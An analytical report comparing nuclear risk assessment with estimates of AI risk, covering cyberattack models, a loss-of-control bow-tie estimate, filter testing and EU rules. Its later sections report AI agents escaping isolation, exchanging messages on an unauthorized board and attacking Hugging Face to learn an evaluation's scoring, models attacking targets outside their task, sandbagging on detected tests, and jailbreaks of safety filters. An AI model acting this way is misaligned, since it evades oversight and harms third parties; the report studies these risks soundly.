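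Pessimistic assumptions can also make a change to the plant look safer than it is. Suppose a fire study assumes that any fire in a certain room disables both diesels. Its estimate of total risk will be too high, but its estimate of the added risk from testing the diesels less often will be too low, because it already counts them as lost. Reviewers therefore need to know which parts of the model are pessimistic as well as how large the total is.

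### Do many small increases add up?

One reason the NRC staff want owners to track approved changes is that the changes can reinforce one another. The diesel request adds 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Suppose the owner also wants fewer drills on the steam-driven pump, which would raise its failure probability from 0.1 to 0.15 and add 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ by itself. Together the changes add more than the sum of 5.1 × 10⁻⁶:

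0.03 × 0.0024 × 0.15 − 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ = 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ per year

An owner who calculates both changes from the old PRA, instead of updating it after the first change, will miss the difference.

Errors also add up across changes. Suppose a plant makes ten changes like the one with an error factor of 10, each with a mean of 8 × 10⁻⁷. None is large enough to require calculating the plant's total CDF, but the ten means add up to 8 × 10⁻⁶. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel, and the 95th percentile of the total will be about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If they all come from the same mistaken assumption, such as a common-cause share that is too low, the 95th percentile will be 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is three times the largest single increase the NRC normally considers.

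An increase of 10⁻⁵ a year at every plant would be far too small to see in Hunter's precursor counts. A limit on the accumulated mean increase, which Regulatory Guide 1.174 lacks, would address the problem more directly.

### Two views of defense in depth

The remaining protection against a wrong estimate is an extra layer of equipment or procedures that does not depend on the estimate. In a 1999 conference paper, J.N. Sorensen, George Apostolakis and two colleagues connected with the NRC's advisory committee described two views of how many layers a plant needs.

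Under the structuralist view, designers ask what would happen if each barrier failed and add another, however reliable the first appears. Under the rationalist view, they calculate the risk, examine the uncertainty, and add layers where the uncertainty is too large. A rationalist might accept the sodium reactor with a single damper if good tests supported its failure rate, while a structuralist would want a second damper anyway. The Breakthrough Institute makes a rationalist objection to Part 53's ban on relying on a single feature.

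Sorensen and his colleagues suggested a compromise, in which regulators would require the main layers whatever the estimated risk, and use risk estimates to decide how much redundancy each layer needs. Regulatory Guide 1.174 works similarly. An owner has to preserve a reasonable balance among the four layers, but the redundancy within a system should depend on how often the plant will need that system, what happens if it fails, and how uncertain the analysts are. The NRC staff add that they do not want to prevent changes in how a plant achieves defense in depth.

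In 2016 the NRC's commissioners said they did not want a formal agency-wide test of how much defense in depth is enough, as the Nuclear Energy Institute pointed out in its comments to the agency. Such a test would make decisions more predictable, but it would require a number for how much uncertainty a layer must cover, and nobody can calculate that number for hazards outside the model.

The rationalist view works well for uncertainties that analysts can measure, such as in a valve's failure rate, but poorly for omissions. At the coastal plant whose analysis omitted the wave, the true CDF was about eight times the top of the estimated range. An owner who added only enough protection to cover that range would still have been unprepared. A fixed requirement for a power supply would have helped, but only if someone had thought to put the supply on high ground.

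## What risk estimates exist for AI, and how are they made?

Analysts can estimate how often a diesel generator fails because operators have recorded thousands of starts. General-purpose AI systems, such as those behind chatbots, have short records and change every few months. There are no records of the worst outcomes people fear from them. Since 2025, several groups have nevertheless published risk estimates and methods for making them.

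### Capability, judgment and risk

People often use three kinds of statement as if each were a risk estimate. The table gives examples for an invented AI system that is good at hacking. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

| Statement | What it describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "It solved 30 of 40 hacking tasks." | What the system can do in a test | Who would use it, against whom, and with what damage |
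| "The risk of serious misuse is low." | Someone's verdict | How low, and compared with what limit |
| "There is a 1 in 50 chance that it adds more than $1 billion to next year's ransomware losses." | The likelihood and size of a harm | Whether the number is right |

In the Oxford-led review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that capability tests cannot express risk by themselves. They found little guidance on how to feed test results into a wider risk model. The tests can also mismeasure capability, because testers may give a system fewer attempts or worse tools than real users would, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the score. A poor result is therefore weak evidence that a system cannot do something.

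AI companies mostly judge test results against capability thresholds. In 2025, for example, one of OpenAI's thresholds was whether a model could give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A company that finds its model has crossed a threshold adds safeguards or restricts the release. The threshold does not include a probability of harm, so the company cannot use it to calculate whether the safeguards reduce the harm enough.

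Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies treat a threshold as a reason to stop development or withhold a model, while others use a series of thresholds that each trigger stricter protection. Many companies leave no safety margin in case tests miss a capability or users get around safeguards, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for one. The code accepts risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", as well as in numbers.

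Some developers have begun writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, but these cover only some of the risks. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025) reports that its author, who used to assess risk at ExxonMobil, knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of residual risk, the risk left after safeguards. MIRI campaigns against building superhuman AI, and this is one engineer's impression, not a systematic survey, but it fits the reliance on thresholds that the Oxford-led review describes.

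### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

The closest imitation of nuclear practice is *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a research group. It argues that assessors cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, the way they can divide a power plant. Assessors instead start from what the system can do, what it knows, what it can access, and which parts of society it could affect.

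For each feature of an AI system, assessors ask what harm would become possible if that feature were as strong as it plausibly could be and everything else stayed the same. They consider harm from competence, such as a system that plans a cyberattack well, and from incompetence, such as one that misjudges a financial market it was asked to manage. They then trace each scenario step by step from the system to the people harmed, and work backward from known kinds of harm to check for paths they missed. In more thorough versions, they also examine pairs of features that are dangerous only in combination.

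Assessors next estimate the chance of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a system can help plan a certain attack, a 2 percent chance that someone then uses it for that purpose during the year, and a 5 percent chance that the attack succeeds:

0.5 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 2,000

The team does not report that figure as a point estimate. It places the scenario in one of nine likelihood levels, most of which cover a factor of ten, and one of six severity levels. A standard table then converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. These are two of its likelihood rows, turned on their side:

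| Severity | Deaths, at least | Risk level if the chance is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 | Risk level if it is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Tragic | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Severe | 700 | 6 | 2 |
| Devastating | 40,000 | 7 | 4 |
| Extreme | 3.5 million | 8 | 5 |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million | 9 | 7 |

The last row shows why "low" is a poor summary. A one-in-a-million chance of the worst outcome gets a higher risk level than a 1-in-50 chance of 700 deaths.

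If the attack in the example would kill 1,000 people, the scenario is at level 4. A colleague who thought misuse ten times as likely would put it at level 5. The bands hide many such disagreements, partly by design, because Wisakanto and colleagues want to avoid false precision. But each combination of bands covers a wide range. The one in the example runs from a 1 in 10,000 chance of 700 deaths to a 1 in 1,000 chance of almost 40,000, so the expected number of deaths is more than 500 times higher at the top than at the bottom.

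Assessors base the numbers on whatever evidence they can find. If testers got past a safety filter in 30 percent of attempts, the team can use that figure as partial evidence for one step, after considering how closely the test resembled real use. For steps that depend on how society reacts, the team relies mainly on structured expert judgment. The team must record its assumptions, its evidence and how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong. When assessors disagree, they compare their reasons and keep the highest estimate that remains well justified.

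The headline result is the highest risk level found in the assessment, so averaging can't hide a serious scenario. But a system with twenty scenarios at level 6 gets the same headline result as a system with one. A separate table shows how many scenarios the team found at each combination of likelihood and severity.

In 2025 the tool was an early spreadsheet version in its first user tests. Specialists from other high-risk fields had reviewed the method, but their review checked the procedure and not the estimates. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that estimates for unprecedented events will be imprecise, that another team may not be able to reproduce them, and that they are hard to validate without historical data. They also warn that assessors with the wrong incentives could badly distort the results.

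### Multiplying the steps of a cyberattack

Misuse that already happens gives modelers more to work with. In 2025 SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, built nine risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each covers one type of attacker, target and method, such as a moderately skilled criminal group attacking small companies with ransomware. The modelers calculate the expected yearly damage from three quantities:

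Expected damage = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

They divide the chance of success into the steps an attacker has to complete, such as getting into the network, gaining fuller control of a computer, and moving to other machines. They first estimate every quantity for attackers who do not use AI, mostly from data collected before 2024, and a cybersecurity expert reviews the figures. Then they ask how AI would change each one.

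With invented figures, suppose there are 5,000 attempts a year, each attack has four steps with success rates of 50, 40, 50 and 30 percent, and each success costs the victim $200,000. About 3 percent of attempts succeed. If AI raises the success rate of every step by a fifth and the number of attempts by half, the damage roughly triples:

Without AI: 5,000 × 0.03 × $200,000 = $30 million

With AI: 7,500 × 0.062 × $200,000 = $93 million

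Small errors multiply in the same way. If AI raised each success rate by only a tenth, the second figure would be $66 million.

The modelers asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate figures like "a fifth," because they can't be read directly off a test score. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks: Cybench, which has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The experts estimated how likely a given attacker would be to complete a given step with the help of an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Each gave a best guess, an upper and a lower bound, and their confidence that the truth lay between the bounds. Experienced forecasters then led the experts in discussing their differences, and the experts estimated again. A computer combined the answers by random sampling, as in a nuclear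 PRA.

This took eight weeks and cost about $10,000 for one scenario, so the modelers used human experts for only that one. To cover more scenarios, they tested a language model as a substitute. Its probabilities were reasonably close to the experts', but its figures for the number of attackers and the damage were more conservative. This partial agreement doesn't show that either set of estimates is accurate.

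The most useful results concern the individual steps of an attack, because a defender could use them to decide where to spend money. Without AI, gaining fuller control of a computer was a bigger obstacle for attackers than spreading to other machines. With the best AI systems of late 2025, spreading was the bigger obstacle, because most of the estimated help from AI was in gaining control. The estimated damage also depended much more on BountyBench scores than on Cybench scores, probably because the BountyBench tasks are harder and more realistic. The estimates became more uncertain for more capable systems, since the experts had seen what current systems could do but had to imagine the effects of systems that solved every task.

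The risk models have serious gaps, most of which SaferAI acknowledges. It had not compared the estimates with actual incidents, and it warned against using them directly for decisions. The modelers treated the quantities as independent, although an attacker who is good at one step is probably good at the next. They also held defenses constant, but companies that were losing money would improve their security, which would make the estimates too high. More profitable attacks would also attract more criminals, which would make the estimates too low. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

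Ziosi and colleagues also describe a different approach, which estimates how much AI lowers an attacker's costs at the hardest points of an attack. They call risk modeling for the most advanced AI systems "nascent" compared with the practice in other safety-critical industries. Their co-authors include Wisakanto and several SaferAI researchers, who build such risk models themselves.

### A bow-tie model of losing control

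Loss of control, in which an advanced AI system pursues its own aims and people can no longer correct it or shut it down, has no incident record. A June 2026 preprint estimated its probability by 2070 at 12.8 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 11.3 to 14.4 percent.

The authors used a bow-tie diagram, which combines a fault tree and an event tree. The feared event is the knot in the middle. On the left are the threats that could cause it, each with barriers that might stop it, and on the right are the consequences, with barriers that might limit them. For each threat, the authors multiplied its probability by the chance that every barrier fails. These are their central values:

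| Threat | Probability by 2070 | Chance that all its barriers fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | 0.11 | 1.6% |
| AI gathers power and resources | 18% | 0.11 | 2.0% |
| AI hides its real aims | 20% | 0.14 | 2.7% |
| People can no longer change its values | 12% | 0.12 | 1.5% |
| AI defeats the off-switch | 14% | 0.16 | 2.2% |
| People use a working AI as a weapon | 10% | 0.25 | 2.5% |

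The contributions add up to about 12.4 percent. The published figure is slightly higher because some of the ranges extend further above their central values than below them.

The arithmetic is easy to check, but the inputs are the weak point. They come from surveys, essays and policy reports, and in many cases the paper acknowledges in its notes that no source gave the number and that it was inferred. For example, the paper assumes that confining an AI system to an isolated computer fails 60 percent of the time, based partly on informal role-playing games in which a person pretending to be an AI tried to talk another person into releasing it.

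Some of the inputs also overlap. The threat "AI defeats the off-switch" has redundant off-switches as one of its barriers, so the calculation multiplies two estimates of much the same failure. Limits on computing power protect against three of the six threats, and techniques for keeping AI to its intended goals protect against three. If either proved ineffective, three threats would become more likely together.

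The narrow interval is misleading because the calculation drew each input independently from its range, so high values for some inputs mostly cancelled low values for others. But the inputs come from a small group of writers who may share the same mistakes, so they could all be too high or too low together. The total would be about 4 percent if every input were at the bottom of its range and about 30 percent if every input were at the top. Nuclear risk analysts call this kind of dependence the state-of-knowledge correlation, and the calculation leaves it out.

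The paper also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10. It mistakenly describes this as the severity to expect if control is lost, and on that basis treats it as a sign that the later barriers would usually work. But the paper's formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8 percent chance of losing control. Without that factor the result is about 14, which is above the top of the scale because the formula adds up the scores of six consequences.

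The authors note that their estimate agrees with those of other experts, but this is weak support because they built it from the same experts' opinions. One source is a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about human extinction or a similar disaster. MIRI's engineer cites the survey's median answer, which was 5 or 10 percent depending on the question's wording. Wording alone can therefore double the median, a larger effect than the whole width of the bow-tie model's interval.

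Spread evenly over the years to 2070, a 12.8 percent risk is about 0.3 percent a year. Few people who worry about this risk expect it to be spread evenly, so the total doesn't show how dangerous next year is, which someone deciding whether to release a system would want to know.

### Is it too early for numbers?

Supporters of early quantification argue that people who estimate a number have to state their assumptions, which others can then criticize. For example, every input to the bow-tie model is published, so a reader can recalculate the total, see where the 60 percent came from and find the mistake in the severity score. A reader can't check a statement that the risk is "low" this way. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study also drew useful criticism because it gave numbers that others could examine.

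Waiting for better data is also risky. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before the evidence is clear or risk being unprepared. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that an estimate need not be precise to be useful when the possible harm is very large. A one-in-a-million chance of 500 million deaths amounts to 500 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-thousand chance to 500,000. Either would justify some effort at prevention.

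MIRI's engineer uses rough numbers in a similar way. A well-run refinery accepts at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from any single source of risk. In the 1940s, the physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave the atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was more than about 3 in a million. The survey's 5 percent is about four orders of magnitude above Compton's limit, so even a large error would leave the risk far outside what industry tolerates. But this argument holds only if the survey answers are at least roughly connected to the real risk. The engineer also notes that the answers cover the whole field rather than one project in one year, and leave out the benefits of AI.

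The case against numerical risk estimates is that people tend to remember the number and forget the assumptions. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when decision-makers use it to compare different kinds of risk or allocate money. Discrimination and other rights violations are hard to express as a number, and may get less attention if every other risk has one. A company could also choose favorable inputs and present the result as a finding. Wisakanto and colleagues try to limit these problems by using wide bands and requiring a written scenario and reasons with each number, but later readers may still quote the number alone.

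People also disagree about whether breaking a risk into steps improves the estimate. After SaferAI published its cyber models, one critic argued that the modelers should simply ask experts how much total damage they expect, because experts can then allow for things that a chain of steps leaves out, such as companies improving their defenses or governments intervening. The critic added that if experts agree about each narrow step but disagree about the total, the modelers' own choices are hiding that disagreement.

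The modelers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single broad question can lead each expert to imagine a different scenario. They cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s that favored the step-by-step approach, but conceded that those might not apply to AI. They also wanted to know which steps contribute most to the risk, which a single total does not show. The critic seems right about the total, because an omitted reaction by defenders could change it more than any error in a single step. The modelers have the better case for choosing where to add protection. Modelers could ask experts for both a direct estimate of the total and estimates of each step, then publish the difference between the two resulting totals, which would give readers some idea of how much the steps leave out.

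Because cyberattacks happen every day, modelers can also check their forecasts of them. SaferAI, for example, could publish a forecast of next year's ransomware losses and compare it with what victims and insurers report. The comparison would be rough because many victims do not report attacks, and it would take several years to separate the effect of AI from ordinary changes in crime. For loss of control, modelers can test only parts of the chain of events, such as how often an AI system evades a monitor in an experiment.

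## Would AI risk estimates earn credit under nuclear standards?

Today's estimates of the most serious AI risks would not earn credit under nuclear standards. An estimate of next year's ransomware losses could meet some of the conditions that nuclear estimates had to meet, but an estimate of the chance of losing control of an AI system could meet almost none. Both require knowing how often the backups fail and whether they fail together, which was the most important question in the diesel request. For AI, the backups are safeguards such as filters that block dangerous answers, monitors that watch what a system does, and limits on who may use it.

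| Condition | The invented nuclear plant | Best AI counterpart | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined end state | Core damage | A successful ransomware attack | For some kinds of misuse |
| A baseline risk and a measurable change | 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, plus 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Estimates of cybercrime with and without AI | Partly, for cybercrime |
| Failure data for each safeguard | Pooled records of diesel starts | Paid and official attempts to get past filters | Not against determined attackers |
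| A consensus standard and peer review | A PRA standard that the NRC has endorsed | Draft methods and some outside testing | No |
| Tests that hold whatever the estimate says | Defense in depth and safety margins | A safety margin in the EU's voluntary code | Partly |
| Monitoring after approval | Failure tracking and inspections | Incident reports under the same code | Partly |

### End states, baselines and reviewers

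Analysts can usually agree on whether a reactor core is damaged. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which helps makers of general-purpose AI show that they comply with EU law, names four risks that signatories must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which it describes as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

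An incident in July 2026 shows how hard that is to apply. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI later contained the agents. One analyst could count this as a loss of control and another as a cyberattack, and they would then disagree about how often control has been lost.

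*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that it is also unsettled whether to measure a system's added risk against a world without AI or against the systems already on sale. Suppose ransomware losses were $30 million a year without AI, $85 million with today's systems, and $93 million after a new release. The new system adds $63 million by the first baseline and $8 million by the second. If every company compared its new system with those already on sale, each release would look minor while the total risk kept rising. Koessler and colleagues worry about a similar spiral, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

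The NRC limits this problem by considering a plant's total risk as well as the change in risk. AI companies tend to judge each kind of risk separately, and Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies' rules for combining those judgments are often missing or unstated.

On peer review, Ziosi and colleagues found little agreement on how outsiders should assess an AI system or what should happen to the results. They cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes block publication. The EU code requires evaluators who don't depend financially on the company, but a company that searches early and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without them if it allows for the extra uncertainty. These evaluators test the AI model, whereas nuclear peer reviewers check the risk assessment.

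The closest AI counterpart to a fixed nuclear requirement concerns theft of the model. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, signatories must name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including outsiders comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This resembles the NRC's design basis threat, because the company has to prepare for the attack however unlikely it seems. For misuse, the code lists possible safeguards and leaves the choice to the company. Unlike the General Design Criteria for emergency power, it does not require two independent layers.

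Monitoring has improved most on paper. Signatories must report to the EU's AI Office within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. But these deadlines start only when the company learns of its model's involvement. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on July 16. Four days later, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it. Ziosi and colleagues describe monitoring as largely voluntary and fragmented where no such rules apply.

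### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose a company claims that its filter fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent attempts would be 0.999ⁿ. To support the claim with 95 percent confidence, testers need enough attempts to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

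The same calculation gave the number of tests required for digital safety systems at nuclear plants. A single failure during testing raises that number by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Running 3,000 prompts through a filter is easy, but an estimate based on the results assumes that the trials are independent and typical of real use, and that the filter will not change afterwards.

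A diesel generator faces much the same demand in a test as in a blackout, but an attacker looks for requests the testers missed. A filter that fails once in 1,000 random attempts offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. The attacker has a 63 percent chance of getting through within 1,000 independent attempts and a 95 percent chance within 3,000, the same number the testers needed. An attacker who gets through can reuse or share the method, and the filter may then fail almost every time.

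*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu et al., 2025) reports tests of filters that the AI company Anthropic built around one of its models. In more than 3,000 hours of trying, none of 183 people found a general method that got a prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic then built a version that refused far fewer harmless requests. In automated tests of this version, attacks succeeded 4.4 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent without the filters. When the company opened it to the public for a week in February 2025, four people passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a general method, so the prototype's test results were weak evidence about the later version.

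The UK government's AI Security Institute has had similar results. It reported in December 2025 that its experts had found a general way past the safeguards of every system they had tested. But getting past them was becoming harder. One model took about ten minutes of expert time, and another released six months later took more than seven hours.

Hours of skilled effort are therefore a more useful measure than failures per attempt. A regulator can also compare them with the hours its assumed attacker could spend. The code's ten professionals would put in about 5,000 hours over three months. That benchmark covers theft rather than misuse, but it shows how far a seven-hour result is from protection against a well-funded group.

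### When trials or safeguards are linked

Companies often rely on several safeguards at once and may be tempted to multiply their failure rates. Suppose a model's training to refuse dangerous requests fails 2 percent of the time, and so does a separate filter. If they failed independently, a request would get past both 0.04 percent of the time. But if half of the filter's failures came from tricks that also defeat the refusal training, the β method from the nuclear example would give a very different result:

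P(both fail) ≈ 0.02² + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0104

That is about 1 percent, or 26 times the independent figure. The 50 percent share is invented, and there is no established figure. To estimate the share, testers would have to attack all the safeguards together and record which ones each successful method defeats.

The July agents show the same problem among the trials themselves. If all 1,200 had behaved well, an analyst who treated them as independent could have claimed a failure rate below 1 in 400. But the agents were sharing messages, so they were closer to a single trial than to 1,200 separate ones.

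Human error can also make different systems fail for the same reason. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The company traced the breaches to misconfigured tests, so using different models gave little protection.

Some systems can also tell when someone is testing them. METR thought the July agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. The EU code also asks companies to guard against a model that detects a test and deliberately underperforms. Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of 3,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 are evidence about real use, and the testers would not know which ones they were. If all 300 were clean, they would support a claim of 1 in 100, not the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000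 clean trials would support.

Training can make this worse. MIRI's reliability engineer distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tire on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. Training a model to pass a test for deception may make it deceive less, or it may make its deception harder to detect, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. Crews can find a standby diesel generator's hidden faults by starting it, because a diesel behaves the same when tested.

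Failure data also go out of date quickly. In September 2026, The Next Web reported on the UK institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's hacking filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task. The figure for an earlier OpenAI model was 6.3 percent, so an estimate based on that model would have been too low by more than a factor of four. The tests show how much the filters would have to stop, but not how well they work.

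### Where rules already count on safeguards

Under the EU code, a company sets risk tiers for its models, defined at least partly by capability, and describes the safeguards each tier requires. It may go ahead with a highly capable model if it judges the risk acceptable with those safeguards in place, which in nuclear terms means taking credit for them. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that setting the tiers in advance stops companies from waiting until just before a release to decide what risk is unacceptable.

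The proof that the code asks for has several parts:

- The safeguards must be sufficiently robust against people who try to get around them.
- The more the decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the company must test it.
- The company must leave a safety margin, which takes into account that people may bypass or disable safeguards.
- It must compare the risk with the safeguards in place with what the model can do when testers draw out its full abilities.
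- It must list foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

The fourth item resembles calculating the blackout sequence with and without the portable generator. But the code sets neither a failure rate that a safeguard must achieve nor the size of the margin, so two companies could test the same filter, choose different margins and reach opposite decisions.

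The code also exempts a company from using outside evaluators for a risk if its new model is "similarly safe" to a reference model. The new model qualifies if it scores no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, and if there is no known reason to expect materially more risk from it. This exemption is the nearest AI counterpart to Regulatory Guide 1.174's category of very small increases, though it rests on test scores instead of a risk estimate. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025, even if it never went through the code's full assessment, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risk unacceptable. A company that relies on such a model therefore assumes that its risk was acceptable.

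The code is voluntary, and its drafters expected the safety chapter to matter to only 5 to 15 companies. The EU now also has a binding ban that depends on safeguards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that since December 2, 2026, companies may not sell AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless adequate safeguards reliably prevent it. Under the accompanying recitals, adequate measures should reflect the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The firm thinks that a company relying on its terms of use alone would struggle to prove that its measures are adequate. The summary doesn't mention a numerical standard for this ban either.

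The EU's AI Office has only begun to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

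Companies' own frameworks count on safeguards as well. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the EU code. These documents can change quickly. Semafor reported that Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In September, OpenAI began releasing Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for hacking, but gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities. OpenAI itself decided whether that limit was good enough, whereas a nuclear plant owner would have had to persuade the NRC, at least for a change of that importance.

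### When should safeguards earn credit?

Regulators could give credit now, but only to narrow safeguards whose failures people can count. A filter against sexual images of real people is a good candidate. The bad outcome is fairly easy to recognize, people attempt it often, and victims and users can report failures. If a company audited 100,000 real attempts and found 50 that got through, it could estimate a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, which would already include attempts by determined users. The estimate would be too low if the auditors missed some failures, and it would need updating after every significant change to the model.

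The same approach does not work for a filter against help with biological weapons. Real attempts are rare, a successful one may go unnoticed, and a single failure could matter more than thousands of bad images. A regulator could still cap the filter's credit, for example by assuming that it fails at least one time in ten, however good its test results, and asking whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Results from Anthropic's public challenge suggest that skilled attackers might succeed more often than that.

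Regulators can do without the estimate when the risk would be acceptable even with every safeguard switched off. The NRC accepts this reasoning for software that controls rarely needed valves. The same reasoning helps with weak AI models, but the estimate is least needed for those.

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk estimates should inform decisions without determining them. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is tolerable and use that limit to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when they release a model. They cite US nuclear regulation as a rare example of using risk limits indirectly, to work out which safety measures to require. They favor capability thresholds mainly because testers can measure capability much more reliably than risk. They also think a risk limit would force companies to say in advance how much harm they accept, and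 would let them compare, for instance, cyber and biological risks in the same units.

They acknowledge that a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate, and that the uncertainty gives it room to do so. They suggest using outside assessors and asking a different one about each step of an attack, so that nobody can aim for a convenient total. They also acknowledge that society has no agreed limit to adopt. In one survey they cite, acceptable frequencies for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year across industries and countries.

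Later work has moved partly in their direction. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argued for tiers based on expected harm, each linked to specific safeguards. The EU code, published a month later, requires tiers based on capability and allows companies to add risk estimates. The code's approach fits the evidence, since no current AI risk estimate is reliable enough to decide a release by itself.

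But "inform" is a loose requirement. At Davis-Besse, NRC staff had a risk estimate above their own limits and still allowed the delay. An AI company could likewise cite a low estimate and explain away a high one. Koessler and colleagues offer a partial remedy, in which an estimate above the limit triggers a notice to the board or the regulator, or more testing. A regulator could go further and let estimates tighten requirements but not relax them, which would give companies less reason to produce low estimates. The NRC's 1979 instructions came close to such a rule by letting staff use risk assessment techniques to rank accidents but not as the main basis for decisions.

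The most cautious position is to give no credit until failure data exist. MIRI's engineer comes close to this position, noting that mature industries do not begin operations unless they can guarantee safety with the required confidence. The July incidents support this view, because isolation, one of the simplest safeguards to describe, failed at two leading companies during their own tests. Ziosi and colleagues add that many AI safeguards lack evidence from sustained use.

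Applied strictly, though, the rule might never let a safeguard earn credit. Much of the failure data for pumps and diesels came from plants that were already running, and NRC staff began relaxing rules when there was still little data on shared failures. AI models also change so often that any one of them is unlikely to build up a long record. Companies would have less reason to improve safeguards that never earned credit, because a model with a good filter would face the same restrictions as one with none.

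The rule makes more sense if it asks for data on types of safeguard rather than on each new model, much as nuclear analysts pool failures across plants. The EU code asks companies to report which safeguards failed or were bypassed in a serious incident, and any related patterns, including near misses. If the AI Office combined those reports by type of safeguard and by shared cause, it could begin to build a record like the one nuclear regulators had for ordinary equipment by 1998.
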